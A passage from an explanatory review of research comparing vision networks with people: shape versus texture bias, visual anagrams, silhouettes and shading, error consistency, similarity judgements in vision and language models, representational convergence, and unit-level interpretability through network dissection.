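| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

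A network that relied mainly on texture should do badly with the smoothed pictures and well with the shuffled ones, which keep their texture. The standard ResNet50 did the opposite. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mostly on local shape, and that this may also explain its behaviour on cue-conflict images. Better training more than doubled the share it retained without local shape, so the weakness does not come from the convolutional design alone. But newer designs and more data do not guarantee an improvement, since EfficientNet trained on some 300 million extra pictures and still retained only 24% without local shape.

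The 80% for reduced texture is probably higher than it would be for ordinary photographs, because of how Burgert and colleagues chose their pictures. For most categories, they used the photographs that a trained ResNet50 classified most confidently, and they added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. A network tends to be confident when a picture offers several good cues, so it can lose one and still recognise the object from the rest. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet50 retained 62% on average with reduced texture and 24% without local shape. The choice of photographs may not explain the whole drop from 80% to 62%, since the ImageNet classes also require finer distinctions, such as between breeds of dog. The order of the cues stayed the same, and in 88% of the classes performance fell more from the loss of local shape than from the loss of texture.

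Selecting pictures this way favoured ResNet50, so it probably does not explain why people did better. It could have put other networks at a slight disadvantage, since nobody chose the pictures to suit them. Even so, CLIP retained as much as people did without local shape.

A more serious problem is that the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling 36 squares left 18% of the shape and all of the texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments reduce a cue without removing it. Because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture, the gap between 80% and 28% exaggerates how much more the network depends on local shape than on texture. Comparisons within a column of the table are safer because people and networks saw images altered in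 the same way.

Shuffling also creates straight seams that ordinary photographs don't have. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the seams of an 8-by-8 grid over unshuffled pictures. The standard ResNet50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with the squares shuffled. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35%. The seams interrupt contours a little but leave most of the picture intact, so the standard network's poor results partly reflect difficulty with odd-looking pictures. ConvNeXtV2 and the modern ResNet50 may have an advantage, because their training included pictures with rectangles pasted in from other pictures.

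The scoring rule made the networks look worse than they were. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, a requirement that did not apply to people. When the researchers instead took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer, the share retained without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2. With this scoring, ConvNeXtV2 is about level with people, but the standard ResNet50 is still far behind.

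### Colour in medical images

Burgert and colleagues got a different result when they trained ResNet50 on five collections of medical images, covering tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. Disrupting shape generally lowered accuracy less than it did with everyday photographs. Removing colour lowered accuracy substantially in most of the collections. The exception was the X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Reducing texture lowered accuracy moderately for tissue and blood cells, and only a little for skin and retinas.

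No doctors took part, so the experiment does not show whether these networks differ from experts, who also use colour to judge skin lesions and stained tissue. Some of the networks were also poor classifiers. The retina network was right 58% of the time, and only 44% when each class counted equally, so its results may not apply to a more accurate network.

The order was different again for aerial and satellite pictures, where texture mattered more than in either of the other domains. Many of the classes in these pictures, such as farmland and residential areas, are patterns with no characteristic outline. The cues a network relies on therefore depend heavily on which ones separate the classes in its training data, so a texture bias measured on photographs of animals and furniture may not hold for X-rays or aerial pictures.

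### The same pieces, a different animal

To test directly whether networks use global shape, Doshi and colleagues made pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square patches, arranged differently in a 4-by-4 grid. In one pair, for example, one arrangement shows a wolf and the other shows an elephant. A network therefore cannot use the colours and textures of the patches to tell the two animals apart.

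The researchers made these visual anagrams with an image generator, a program that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the generator computes one change that would make the picture look more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. It moves the second change back into the original arrangement, combines it with the first and applies both to the picture. After enough steps, both arrangements show a recognisable animal.

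The test uses 72 pairs of pictures, drawn from nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly. A network that always answered "wolf" for a given set of patches would get one picture right and score nothing for the pair. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. People also took the test, seeing each picture for three quarters of a second. The best networks came close to their score.

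Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this ability, as two networks with the same basic design, ViT-B/16, show. One, trained on labelled photographs, labels 76.35% of ImageNet pictures correctly and has a configural shape score of 23.61% (17 of the 72 pairs). The other, SigLIP, trained on pictures paired with text, has a slightly lower ImageNet accuracy of 74.96% but a configural shape score of 77.78% (56 pairs).

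A network could also score low because of the pictures' style, which imitates black paint on a grey background. SigLIP's training pictures probably include more paintings and drawings than ImageNet does, which may explain part of its lead. But the networks' representations suggest that the arrangement matters too. Doshi and colleagues compared EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, with a ResNet50 that solved only 12 pairs. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures with the same patches had the most similar representations. By the final layers, sharing patches made no difference, and pictures of the same animal were the most alike. In ResNet50, pictures with the same patches remained the most alike through the last layer.

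An experiment on DINOv2, a transformer trained on pictures without labels or text, helps explain how a network can do this. DINOv2 normally solves 44 of the 72 pairs. Its score fell sharply when the researchers let each patch in a middle layer draw only on patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they let it draw only on patches farther away. (The network's patches are much smaller than the 16 pieces of the anagram.) The network evidently recognises the animals by combining information from distant parts of the picture.

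Three training methods considerably increased shape bias on cue-conflict images, with little or no gain on the anagrams. The first adds photographs repainted in the style of artworks, so that texture no longer predicts the label. The second is adversarial training, and the third keeps only the most active units in each layer. Training on the repainted photographs seems to make a network rely less on texture without getting it to put the parts together.

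Across all 86 networks, the configural shape score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so they only partly measure the same thing. The configural shape score better predicted whether a network relies on the object or the background, with a correlation of 0.76 against 0.32 for shape bias. Networks that recognise the arrangement of an animal's parts seem less likely to depend on the background, such as snow, but this correlation doesn't show that one ability causes the other.

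### Bare outlines and shading

An anagram still has eyes, ears and fur inside its outline, but whenever only the silhouette can identify an object, even the best networks do worse than people. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, attributes this finding to a study in the journal *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues. They compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, some were patches of texture without an outline, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions.

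*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* compares how well people and networks recognise objects drawn as complete contours and as contours broken into fragments. Both had recognised the original colour pictures perfectly. Some networks struggled with the complete contours, and most did only slightly better than chance with the fragments. People's accuracy with fragments ranged from roughly 20% to 80%, depending on how fragmented the contour was. A network's ability to join fragments into an outline seemed unrelated to how well it recognised objects in general, so networks evidently don't need this ability to perform well on photographs.

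But an object's outline is only part of its shape. Shading shows how a surface curves, and the silhouettes that researchers fill with a foreign texture have no shading. Cutler and colleagues, whose group includes Baker, asked whether this had made networks look worse at recognising shape than they are. They rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 directions and gave each view 100 different textures. They made two versions of each of these 120,000 pictures. One kept the shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, and the other was a flat silhouette filled with the texture.

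They tested five networks: ResNet50 trained in three ways, ViT, and Swin, a transformer in which each image patch draws mainly on its neighbours. With flat silhouettes, the networks' answers matched the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27%, on average. With shading, shape answers rose to about 46% and texture answers fell to 19%. The students' accuracy for shape rose from 87% to 92%, so shading helped the networks more but still left them far behind. The tasks differed, because the students were told to name the shape and the networks had no instructions. But even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer, the networks would have reached only about 62% on the flat silhouettes.

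The standard ResNet50 had a texture bias of 44% on these flat pictures, compared with 70 to 80% on the cue-conflict images. The black backgrounds probably explain part of the difference, which would be consistent with the objection by Burgert and colleagues. The other ResNet50s had been trained on repainted or blurred photographs to reduce texture bias, but their bias was only 2 or 3 points lower than the standard network's.

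Cutler and colleagues also tested whether people and networks use shading in the same way. For objects seen from the front or side, people were right 95% of the time with or without shading. For objects seen from less typical angles, such as from behind, shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94%. Networks gained more from shading on typical views (12 points) than on the others (8 points). The researchers infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. The results fit that explanation, but people had almost no room to improve on typical views, while networks had plenty. The contrast would be more convincing if the task were hard enough to keep people below 95%.

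A network could do badly with shape because it has no information about shape or because it gives that information too little weight. To find out which, Cutler and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ViT on the shaded pictures, leaving its representations unchanged. Its accuracy for shape rose from 62% to 97.7% on those pictures and reached 83.4% on the flat ones, so the representations must already have contained much of the necessary information. However, all 100 models appeared in the retraining, so the result does not show that the retrained network would recognise the shape of an unfamiliar elephant.

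### When "texture" means local shape

Much of the dispute between Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues is about what to call the features that networks use. In the cue-conflict images, texture is whatever style transfer copies, including small pieces of the object. Burgert and colleagues count a piece with a recognisable contour as local shape, and use "texture" only for the fine detail that their filter smooths away. A network that recognises a clock by its numerals would therefore show a texture bias in the cue-conflict test and a reliance on local shape in the suppression test.

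The size of the squares roughly indicates how large these pieces are. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the 9 squares were about 75 pixels across and the 36 squares about 37. The standard ResNet50 performed well with the larger squares and badly with the smaller ones. Much of the information it uses therefore seems to lie in regions between 37 and 75 pixels wide, which is enough for a head or a wheel in many photographs. The extra seams between the smaller squares must account for some of the loss in performance, though.

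BagNet is a convolutional network whose units each respond to only a small area of the picture. Doshi and colleagues report that the version limited to areas 33 pixels wide labels 61% of ImageNet pictures correctly but solves only 4 of the 72 anagram pairs. A network can therefore get most ImageNet labels right without any information about how the parts of an object fit together, so training on ImageNet puts limited pressure on networks to learn this.

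Scrambling silhouettes hurt people but not networks, while shuffling photographs hurt the standard network much more than people. These results are compatible because the two changes removed different information. Baker and colleagues moved the parts of a silhouette around but preserved many of its local edges, so the networks still had the local contours they needed. People lost the overall shape, which was the only cue a silhouette gave them. Burgert and colleagues cut through the parts, which damaged the pieces the network needed, but left the fur and the colours, which people could still use. People can therefore use texture and colour when the shape is gone, which makes them more flexible than the phrase "shape bias" suggests.

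Older convolutional networks with standard training differ most from people, as do some small or efficient designs such as MobileNetV3. Transformers trained with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, come closest, along with DINOv2, which was trained without labels or text. It is hard to tell why, because these networks also learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains. Their advantage is clearest when the inside of the object is visible. When only a silhouette was shown, none of the more than 200 networks in the study by Kato, He and colleagues did as well as people.

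## Do networks group things and make mistakes as people do?

Experiments with silhouettes or shuffled squares start from a guess about which cue matters. Researchers can also compare networks and people without one, by finding out which things each treats as similar or by checking whether both fail on the same pictures. If a network's wolf category worked like the human concept, the network should treat a wolf as more like a dog than like a snowmobile, and it should make more mistakes on the wolves that people find hard to recognise. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar or different.

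### Odd ones out and similarity tables

In a widely used test, people see pictures of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The third object affects how people compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Researchers measure the similarity of two objects by how often people pair them across many third objects. A public dataset contains about 4.7 million such choices, covering 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS picture collection.

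Researchers can give a vision network the same test by recording its activity for each of the three pictures, usually in the second-to-last layer, and measuring how similar the activity is for each pair. The picture left out of the most similar pair counts as the network's choice. Random choices would match a person's a third of the time. People don't always agree with each other either. Avitan and Golan (2025) report in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that when 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, each person's choice matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time. No system can predict one person's choices much better than that.

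A related method gives each pair of objects one similarity score for people and another for the network. The 1,854 objects form about 1.7 million pairs, and the correlation between the two sets of scores summarises the alignment. But a network could get a fairly high correlation by separating animals from tools, even if its arrangement of the animals bore little resemblance to how people arrange them.

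### How error consistency works

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to detect this. It scores every picture simply as right or wrong, and counts two observers as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, they would still agree on a share of the pictures equal to

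*c*(expected) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their accuracies. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected)).

Suppose two observers each label 90% of 200 pictures correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the pictures. If they actually agree in this way on 182 pictures, or 91%, then κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Each observer makes 20 errors, and they have 11 in common, compared with about 2 if the errors were independent. A κ of 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

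The measure counts a person and a network as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if the person calls a bear a dog and the network calls it a truck. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that two systems using the same strategy must make similar errors, but that similar errors do not prove they use the same strategy.

Very accurate networks cannot score highly on this measure. If a network makes only 2 errors on the 200 pictures, its κ with a person who makes 20 is at most 0.17, even if the person also got those 2 wrong. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) states more generally that a network's error consistency with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. The measure is therefore most informative when the pictures are hard enough that both networks and people make plenty of mistakes.

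### Do networks fail on the same pictures as people?

In 2020, networks mostly did not group things or make mistakes as people do. Geirhos and colleagues compared people to sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and to CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The table shows the average error consistency on the cue-conflict images.

| Observers compared | Error consistency |
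|---|---|
| People with other people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) with people | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 with people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S with people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S with ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks made very similar errors to one another, but their errors were nearly unrelated to people's. The consistency between networks and people was also close to zero on line drawings, which have no texture, so misleading textures cannot be the whole explanation. Networks with better ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or pictures with misleading textures.

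Later work found higher error consistency between models and people, but still a gap. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced pictures distorted in ways meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on pictures from across the web, and reported error consistencies with people between 0.15 and 0.45. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated results from an earlier benchmark with confidence intervals, and found that people were still more consistent with each other than the models were with people. The intervals were too wide to clearly separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking, so small differences in such rankings mean little.

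The newest comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the original 2019 experiment. They included large commercial models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The ten people in the 2019 experiment had named 72% of these silhouettes correctly, and 34 of the models did better. The average error consistency between two people was 0.489, and only four of those 34 models were that consistent with people. All four were closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest value. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the human level.

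This is much closer to people than the networks of 2020 came on cue-conflict images, but silhouettes were the pictures on which networks were already improving. Athreya and Malladi also treat accuracy and error consistency as free to vary independently, when a difference in accuracy limits κ. Given the people's average of 72%, a model that named 90% of the silhouettes correctly could reach a κ of at most about 0.44, even if it failed only on silhouettes that nobody recognised. Some of the most accurate models may have missed the human level for that reason alone. This limit cannot explain every case, because several closed models were as accurate as the leading four and still less consistent with people.

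The high accuracy on silhouettes seems to conflict with the study by Kato, He and colleagues, in which none of more than 200 networks matched people. Different test conditions may explain this. In the 2019 experiment, people saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, while the large models had no such limit. The simpler networks also had help, since Athreya and Malladi used 80 other silhouettes to work out which patterns of activity went with which label.

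### The same choice for different reasons

A network and a person may pick the same odd one out of three objects but group the other two by different properties. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) looked for the properties behind such choices. The researchers worked mainly with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They derived 20 million odd-one-out choices from its activity, then searched for a small set of dimensions that would predict those choices. Each object gets a number, zero or above, on each dimension, so a dimension can be read as a property that objects have to a greater or lesser degree. They did the same with human choices, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

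Two raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They judged whether the pictures shared a meaning, such as being food, or an appearance, such as being round, green or stringy. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning. A much larger share of the network's dimensions concerned appearance or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained with text.

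The similarity tables of VGG-16 and people were moderately correlated, at 0.55. The closest pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but even these did not always cover the same things. Animals scored highest on one of the network's dimensions, but some animals scored very low on it, and cages and wire mesh scored high. Looking only at the top pictures would have made it seem that the network had found the category of animals. For many triplets, VGG-16 and people also made the same choice based on different dimensions.

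The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the network. People with time to think about three objects will consider what the objects are for, whereas VGG-16 only learned to label pictures. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely mostly on appearance when they recognise an object at a glance. The result shows that the network's similarities differ from people's considered judgements, but it doesn't show how much they differ from the first stages of human vision.

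### How language models group things

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their groupings might depend more on meaning. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models for the 1,854 THINGS objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also took pictures. The choices yielded 66 dimensions that people could interpret, such as "animal-related". The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in human brain areas that respond to particular kinds of things, such as faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

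Both models are now old. Athreya and Malladi gave newer ones 500 THINGS triplets and scored each answer against the choice most people had made. Always choosing the same position would have scored 39%. None of the seven small vision-language models with public weights did better than that. CLIP, tested on its activity alone, matched people on 49.8% of the triplets. Only ten of the 23 closed models did better than CLIP, though all 23 are far more capable in other respects. The upper limit is about 86%, which is how often the majority choice stays the same when the test is repeated with people.

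The results also depended on the task. When the three items were patches of colour, DINOv2 was the best of the simpler networks, though it had been only average with objects. Correlations between the model rankings on the study's four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. A model can therefore group colours much as people do without grouping objects as they do.

Some human knowledge of objects seems hard to learn from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), names the models as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as emotion, but less close on what a thing feels like or how people move to use it. GPT-4, which had also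 learned from pictures, did better than GPT-3.5, including on touch. The researchers link the improvement to the pictures, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways.

### Boundaries without good examples

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a dress a better example of clothing than a sticking plaster. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether language models capture both the boundaries of categories and these differences in typicality. They digitised three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral with up to 72 billion parameters, and older models such as BERT and Word2Vec.

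To test whether the models' category boundaries matched people's, the researchers took each model's embedding of every item, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They then compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. All the models beat chance, with an average of about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, equalling or beating some models a hundred times larger.

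To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how similar the embedding of an item such as "robin" is to that of its category, "bird", and checked whether people had rated the most similar items as the most typical. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. The layers that best separated the categories generally matched people's typicality ratings less closely than the input layer did.

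The evidence about boundaries is fairly strong, since it holds for so many models. The evidence about typicality is weaker, because a model might store that information in something other than the similarity between two embeddings. For example, it could represent penguins as odd birds in some other way and answer correctly when asked. Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings are not public.

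They also argue that language models compress their categories more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. Their score for a grouping adds the information needed to describe the groups to the spread of the items within each group, and lower is better. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. But those groups were made with k-means, which works by reducing the spread within groups, so they had an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The result is better evidence that human categories do not simply follow distances between embeddings than that models balance compression and nuance differently from people.

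The method used to measure similarity can matter as much as the choice of model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured similarity by listing features, choosing the odd one out, and rating pairs. People's answers gave much the same structure with each method. The language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in people's odd-one-out choices, but its ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%. That model is several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, a study that uses only one kind of question cannot rule out that another kind would have given a different result. Du and colleagues relied on choices and Shani and colleagues on embeddings, which may partly explain why Du and colleagues sound more optimistic.

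### Do networks converge on one representation?

The sixteen networks of 2020 made very similar errors despite their different designs. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola in 2024, may explain such similarities. It holds that networks trained on large and diverse data tend to arrive at the same representation, while networks trained on less data each have their own flaws (Mineault, 2026, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*). The argument is that all the data come from one world, and only one way of arranging things will fit a network trained on enough of it. Huh and colleagues speculate that the brain's visual system arrives at this representation too. If so, larger networks should come to group things as people do without anyone aiming for it.

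The most detailed test of what networks have in common is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026). They computed a similarity table for each of 162 vision models, using 22,248 THINGS pictures. They then broke each table into 50 dimensions and looked for each dimension's counterpart in every other model. A dimension's universality is the average closeness of these matches, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

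The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, and most models had both widely shared and peculiar dimensions. Online participants then looked at the pictures that scored highest on about a thousand of the dimensions. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped pictures at least partly by the kind of object, such as animals or food.

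The shared dimensions were also closer to human judgements. Mahner, Lam and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, and the other half 37%. The difference is reliable, but chance is 33% and people match the majority 68% of the time, so even the more universal half leaves most of the human pattern unexplained. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a somewhat similar result for six newer models. The models whose features people found easiest to understand were those that agreed with people about broad similarities, not those with the best benchmark scores.

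Other findings count against the strong form of the hypothesis. In the study of 162 models, neither size nor ImageNet accuracy had any reliable connection with universality, although the hypothesis says that convergence grows with scale. The peculiar dimensions also contributed as much to each model's similarity table as the shared ones. Mahner, Lam and colleagues summarise three further objections from other researchers:

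- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise simply because networks are wider or deeper. What remains after a correction is mainly agreement about which items are close neighbours, and much less agreement about the overall arrangement.
- Kumar and colleagues (2025) argued that very different representations can produce similar behaviour.
- Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) found that networks for different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, seem to align only when the data have enough information in common.

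Networks could all converge on the same concepts without those concepts matching human ones. The networks of 2020 agreed closely with each other about which pictures were hard, but very little with people. Networks may also resemble each other because they learn from similar material. Mahner, Lam and colleagues note that their models are biased towards tasks that people find useful, and that their pictures show everyday objects. People took the photographs and chose what to put in the middle. Some of the human-like structure may come from these choices, and a network trained on unselected footage from a forest floor, for example, might learn different dimensions.

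### What monkeys and children add

Studying monkeys helps separate what can be learned by looking from what people learn through language and culture. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three macaques on more than ten rules for sorting pictures. The monkeys dragged each picture on a touchscreen to one of two boxes and got juice if they chose the right one. This feedback was their only clue to the rule.

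The monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things in less than a week, with about 90% accuracy. They also learned to separate natural from man-made objects, and mammals from reptiles and amphibians. In three tests with large sets of new pictures, they were right 75 to 93% of the time, and they did about as well with kinds of object that had never appeared in training. They could still tell animate from inanimate things in cartoons and silhouettes, so they did not depend on a single cue such as faces or fur. Their mistakes were understandable, such as those on a coiled snake and on a roast chicken, which the researchers had classed as inanimate.

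But the monkeys failed to learn some of the more abstract rules that people picked up easily. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on the study, describes these as culturally defined categories. Across the tasks, the monkeys performed more like networks trained only on pictures, while people performed more like networks whose training involved language.

A monkey can sort mammals from reptiles without having the word "mammal" or knowing anything about milk glands. Zhang and colleagues say their task does not reveal whether the monkeys represent such a concept. Likewise, a network that sorts the pictures correctly may not represent it. The dimensions that vision networks share may reflect groupings any primate can see, in which case they would cover some of what people know about animals, but far from all of it. Three monkeys are too few to show much about how far individuals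 differ, though all three learned at similar rates.

Children and networks can also draw different conclusions from the same few examples. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught made-up categories, such as "modis", to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small convolutional network. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. In the harder condition, the examples also differed in other respects. With all six pairs of examples labelled in that condition, the children scored 90% on categories defined by shape and 48% on those defined by size, while the network scored 60% on shape and 100% on size.

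The children's preference for shape may come from years of learning words, since many everyday nouns refer to things with a characteristic shape. The network had no such history, and it went through its examples 200 times. Scoring also differed slightly between the two groups, so the exact percentages matter less than the reversal. The children and the network could both learn these categories, but different ones were easy for each. A test that used only patterned objects would not have shown this difference, because both did well on them.

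### Can better predictions identify the better model?

Much of the evidence for alignment comes from comparing how well different networks predict human choices or brain activity. Before making the comparison, researchers often adjust each network's representation by multiplying its activity by a table of weights, chosen to best reproduce the human data. For a layer with 1,000 units, a full table has a million weights. Some adjustment is reasonable, since a network might represent the right properties but weight them wrongly. But with so many adjustable weights, a network with the wrong representation can fit the data as well as a network with the right one.

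Avitan and Golan tested this with a simulation in which they knew the right answer. They fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices. Then they used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show. They fitted all 20 networks to these artificial choices from scratch and checked which predicted them best. If the method worked, the network that had produced the choices would always predict them best, but it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices.

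The method did much better than guessing, which would have been right only 5% of the time, but its mistakes systematically favored some networks. Avitan and Golan trace these mistakes mainly to the fitting, which changes the similarities within a network, and to differences in how many dimensions the fitted representations use. Their result weakens claims that one network is more human-like than another when both have been fitted and their scores are close. It does not affect comparisons without fitting, such as the correlation of 0.55 for VGG-16 or the odd-one-out scores for CLIP.

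Similar doubts apply to comparisons with the brain. Many studies record nerve cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area important for recognising objects, and use a network's activity to predict how strongly each cell will respond to a picture. Mahner, Lam and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions predicted these responses better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models, but they used fitted weights for the predictions. Mineault points out that networks account for only about half of the variation in such cells' responses, and that this has hardly changed in ten years. Some studies found that the most accurate image classifiers predict these responses less well than somewhat less accurate ones.

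Using a network to predict brain activity can also miss properties that only the network has. A network that responds to everything a brain area responds to, and to a thousand other patterns, could still predict that area perfectly if the extra patterns were ignored. Mineault describes a 2026 study by Muzellec and Kar that reversed the test, using brain cells to predict the network's units. This was harder, so the networks seem to contain many dimensions that the recorded cells lack. Adversarially trained networks were easier to predict from the brain, perhaps because some of the extra dimensions are fragile patterns that such training suppresses.

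Mineault suggests how this can be true even though other researchers have found dimensions that brains and networks share. The usual measures give most weight to the dimensions along which pictures differ most. A few large, shared dimensions can therefore produce a good score, while many small ones that exist only in the network barely affect it.

A more demanding test is to use a network to control brain cells. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes such a test in monkeys. Researchers used each network to create a series of pictures that should make a particular cell fire at 11 different rates, some far beyond its usual range. They then showed the pictures to the monkeys and recorded the cell's response. Networks that had predicted the cells' responses about equally well differed in how well their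 pictures controlled the cells.

A network can predict a cell's response to ordinary photographs from a property that merely accompanies the one the cell responds to, as with the wolves on snow. A picture designed to drive the cell's response to an extreme is likely to separate the two properties. If the network has used the wrong one, the cell will not respond as predicted.

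## Can human concepts be found inside a network?

Researchers can record how every unit in a network responds to every picture. They can also switch off any unit and see which concept goes missing, something nobody can do with a chosen cell in a person's brain. So if a network contains something like the concept of a wheel, they should be able to find it.

According to Freiesleben, a part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions. First, the part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, which he calls coactivation. Second, removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's functional role, meaning its effect on the network's answers. For example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot add without it. Coactivation alone is weak evidence, because a unit could be active for every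 picture of a wolf without affecting any label the network gives.

### Matching units to regions of a picture

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known test of coactivation in *Network Dissection*. Each unit in a convolutional layer repeats the same computation across the picture, which gives a map of where it is active. The method compares these maps with the places where people see things:

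1. Collect pictures in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. The researchers' collection covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, parts and objects.
2. Run the pictures through the network and record each unit's map.
3. Find the level of activity that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and count it as "on" only there.
4. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture and measure how well the "on" region overlaps with the region marked for each concept.
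5. Label the unit with the best-matching concept if the overlap score is above 0.04.

The overlap score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, added up over all the pictures:

overlap = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|,

where *M* is the region where the unit is on and *L* is the region marked for the concept.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a slightly different version of the method to VGG-16, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and hangars. None of the labels was "airplane", but unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes, with an overlap of 9.0%. If the unit's active region and the airplane region each covered 1,000 pixels, they would share about 165 of them, since 165 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 165) = 0.09. The unit could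 also separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 85.6% across the two groups.

Freiesleben is unimpressed by such scores. Two regions of 1,000 pixels each need to share only 77 pixels to pass the threshold of 0.04, and even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, few units pass the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. A single concept can also match many units, up to 37 in the case of "airplane".

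The scoring rule explains some of this. In the 2020 version, a unit counts as on at the 1% of positions where it is most active. If airplanes cover only 0.2% of positions, even a unit that is most active exactly where there are airplanes cannot score above 20%. An overlap of 9% therefore doesn't mean the unit is wrong 91% of the time.

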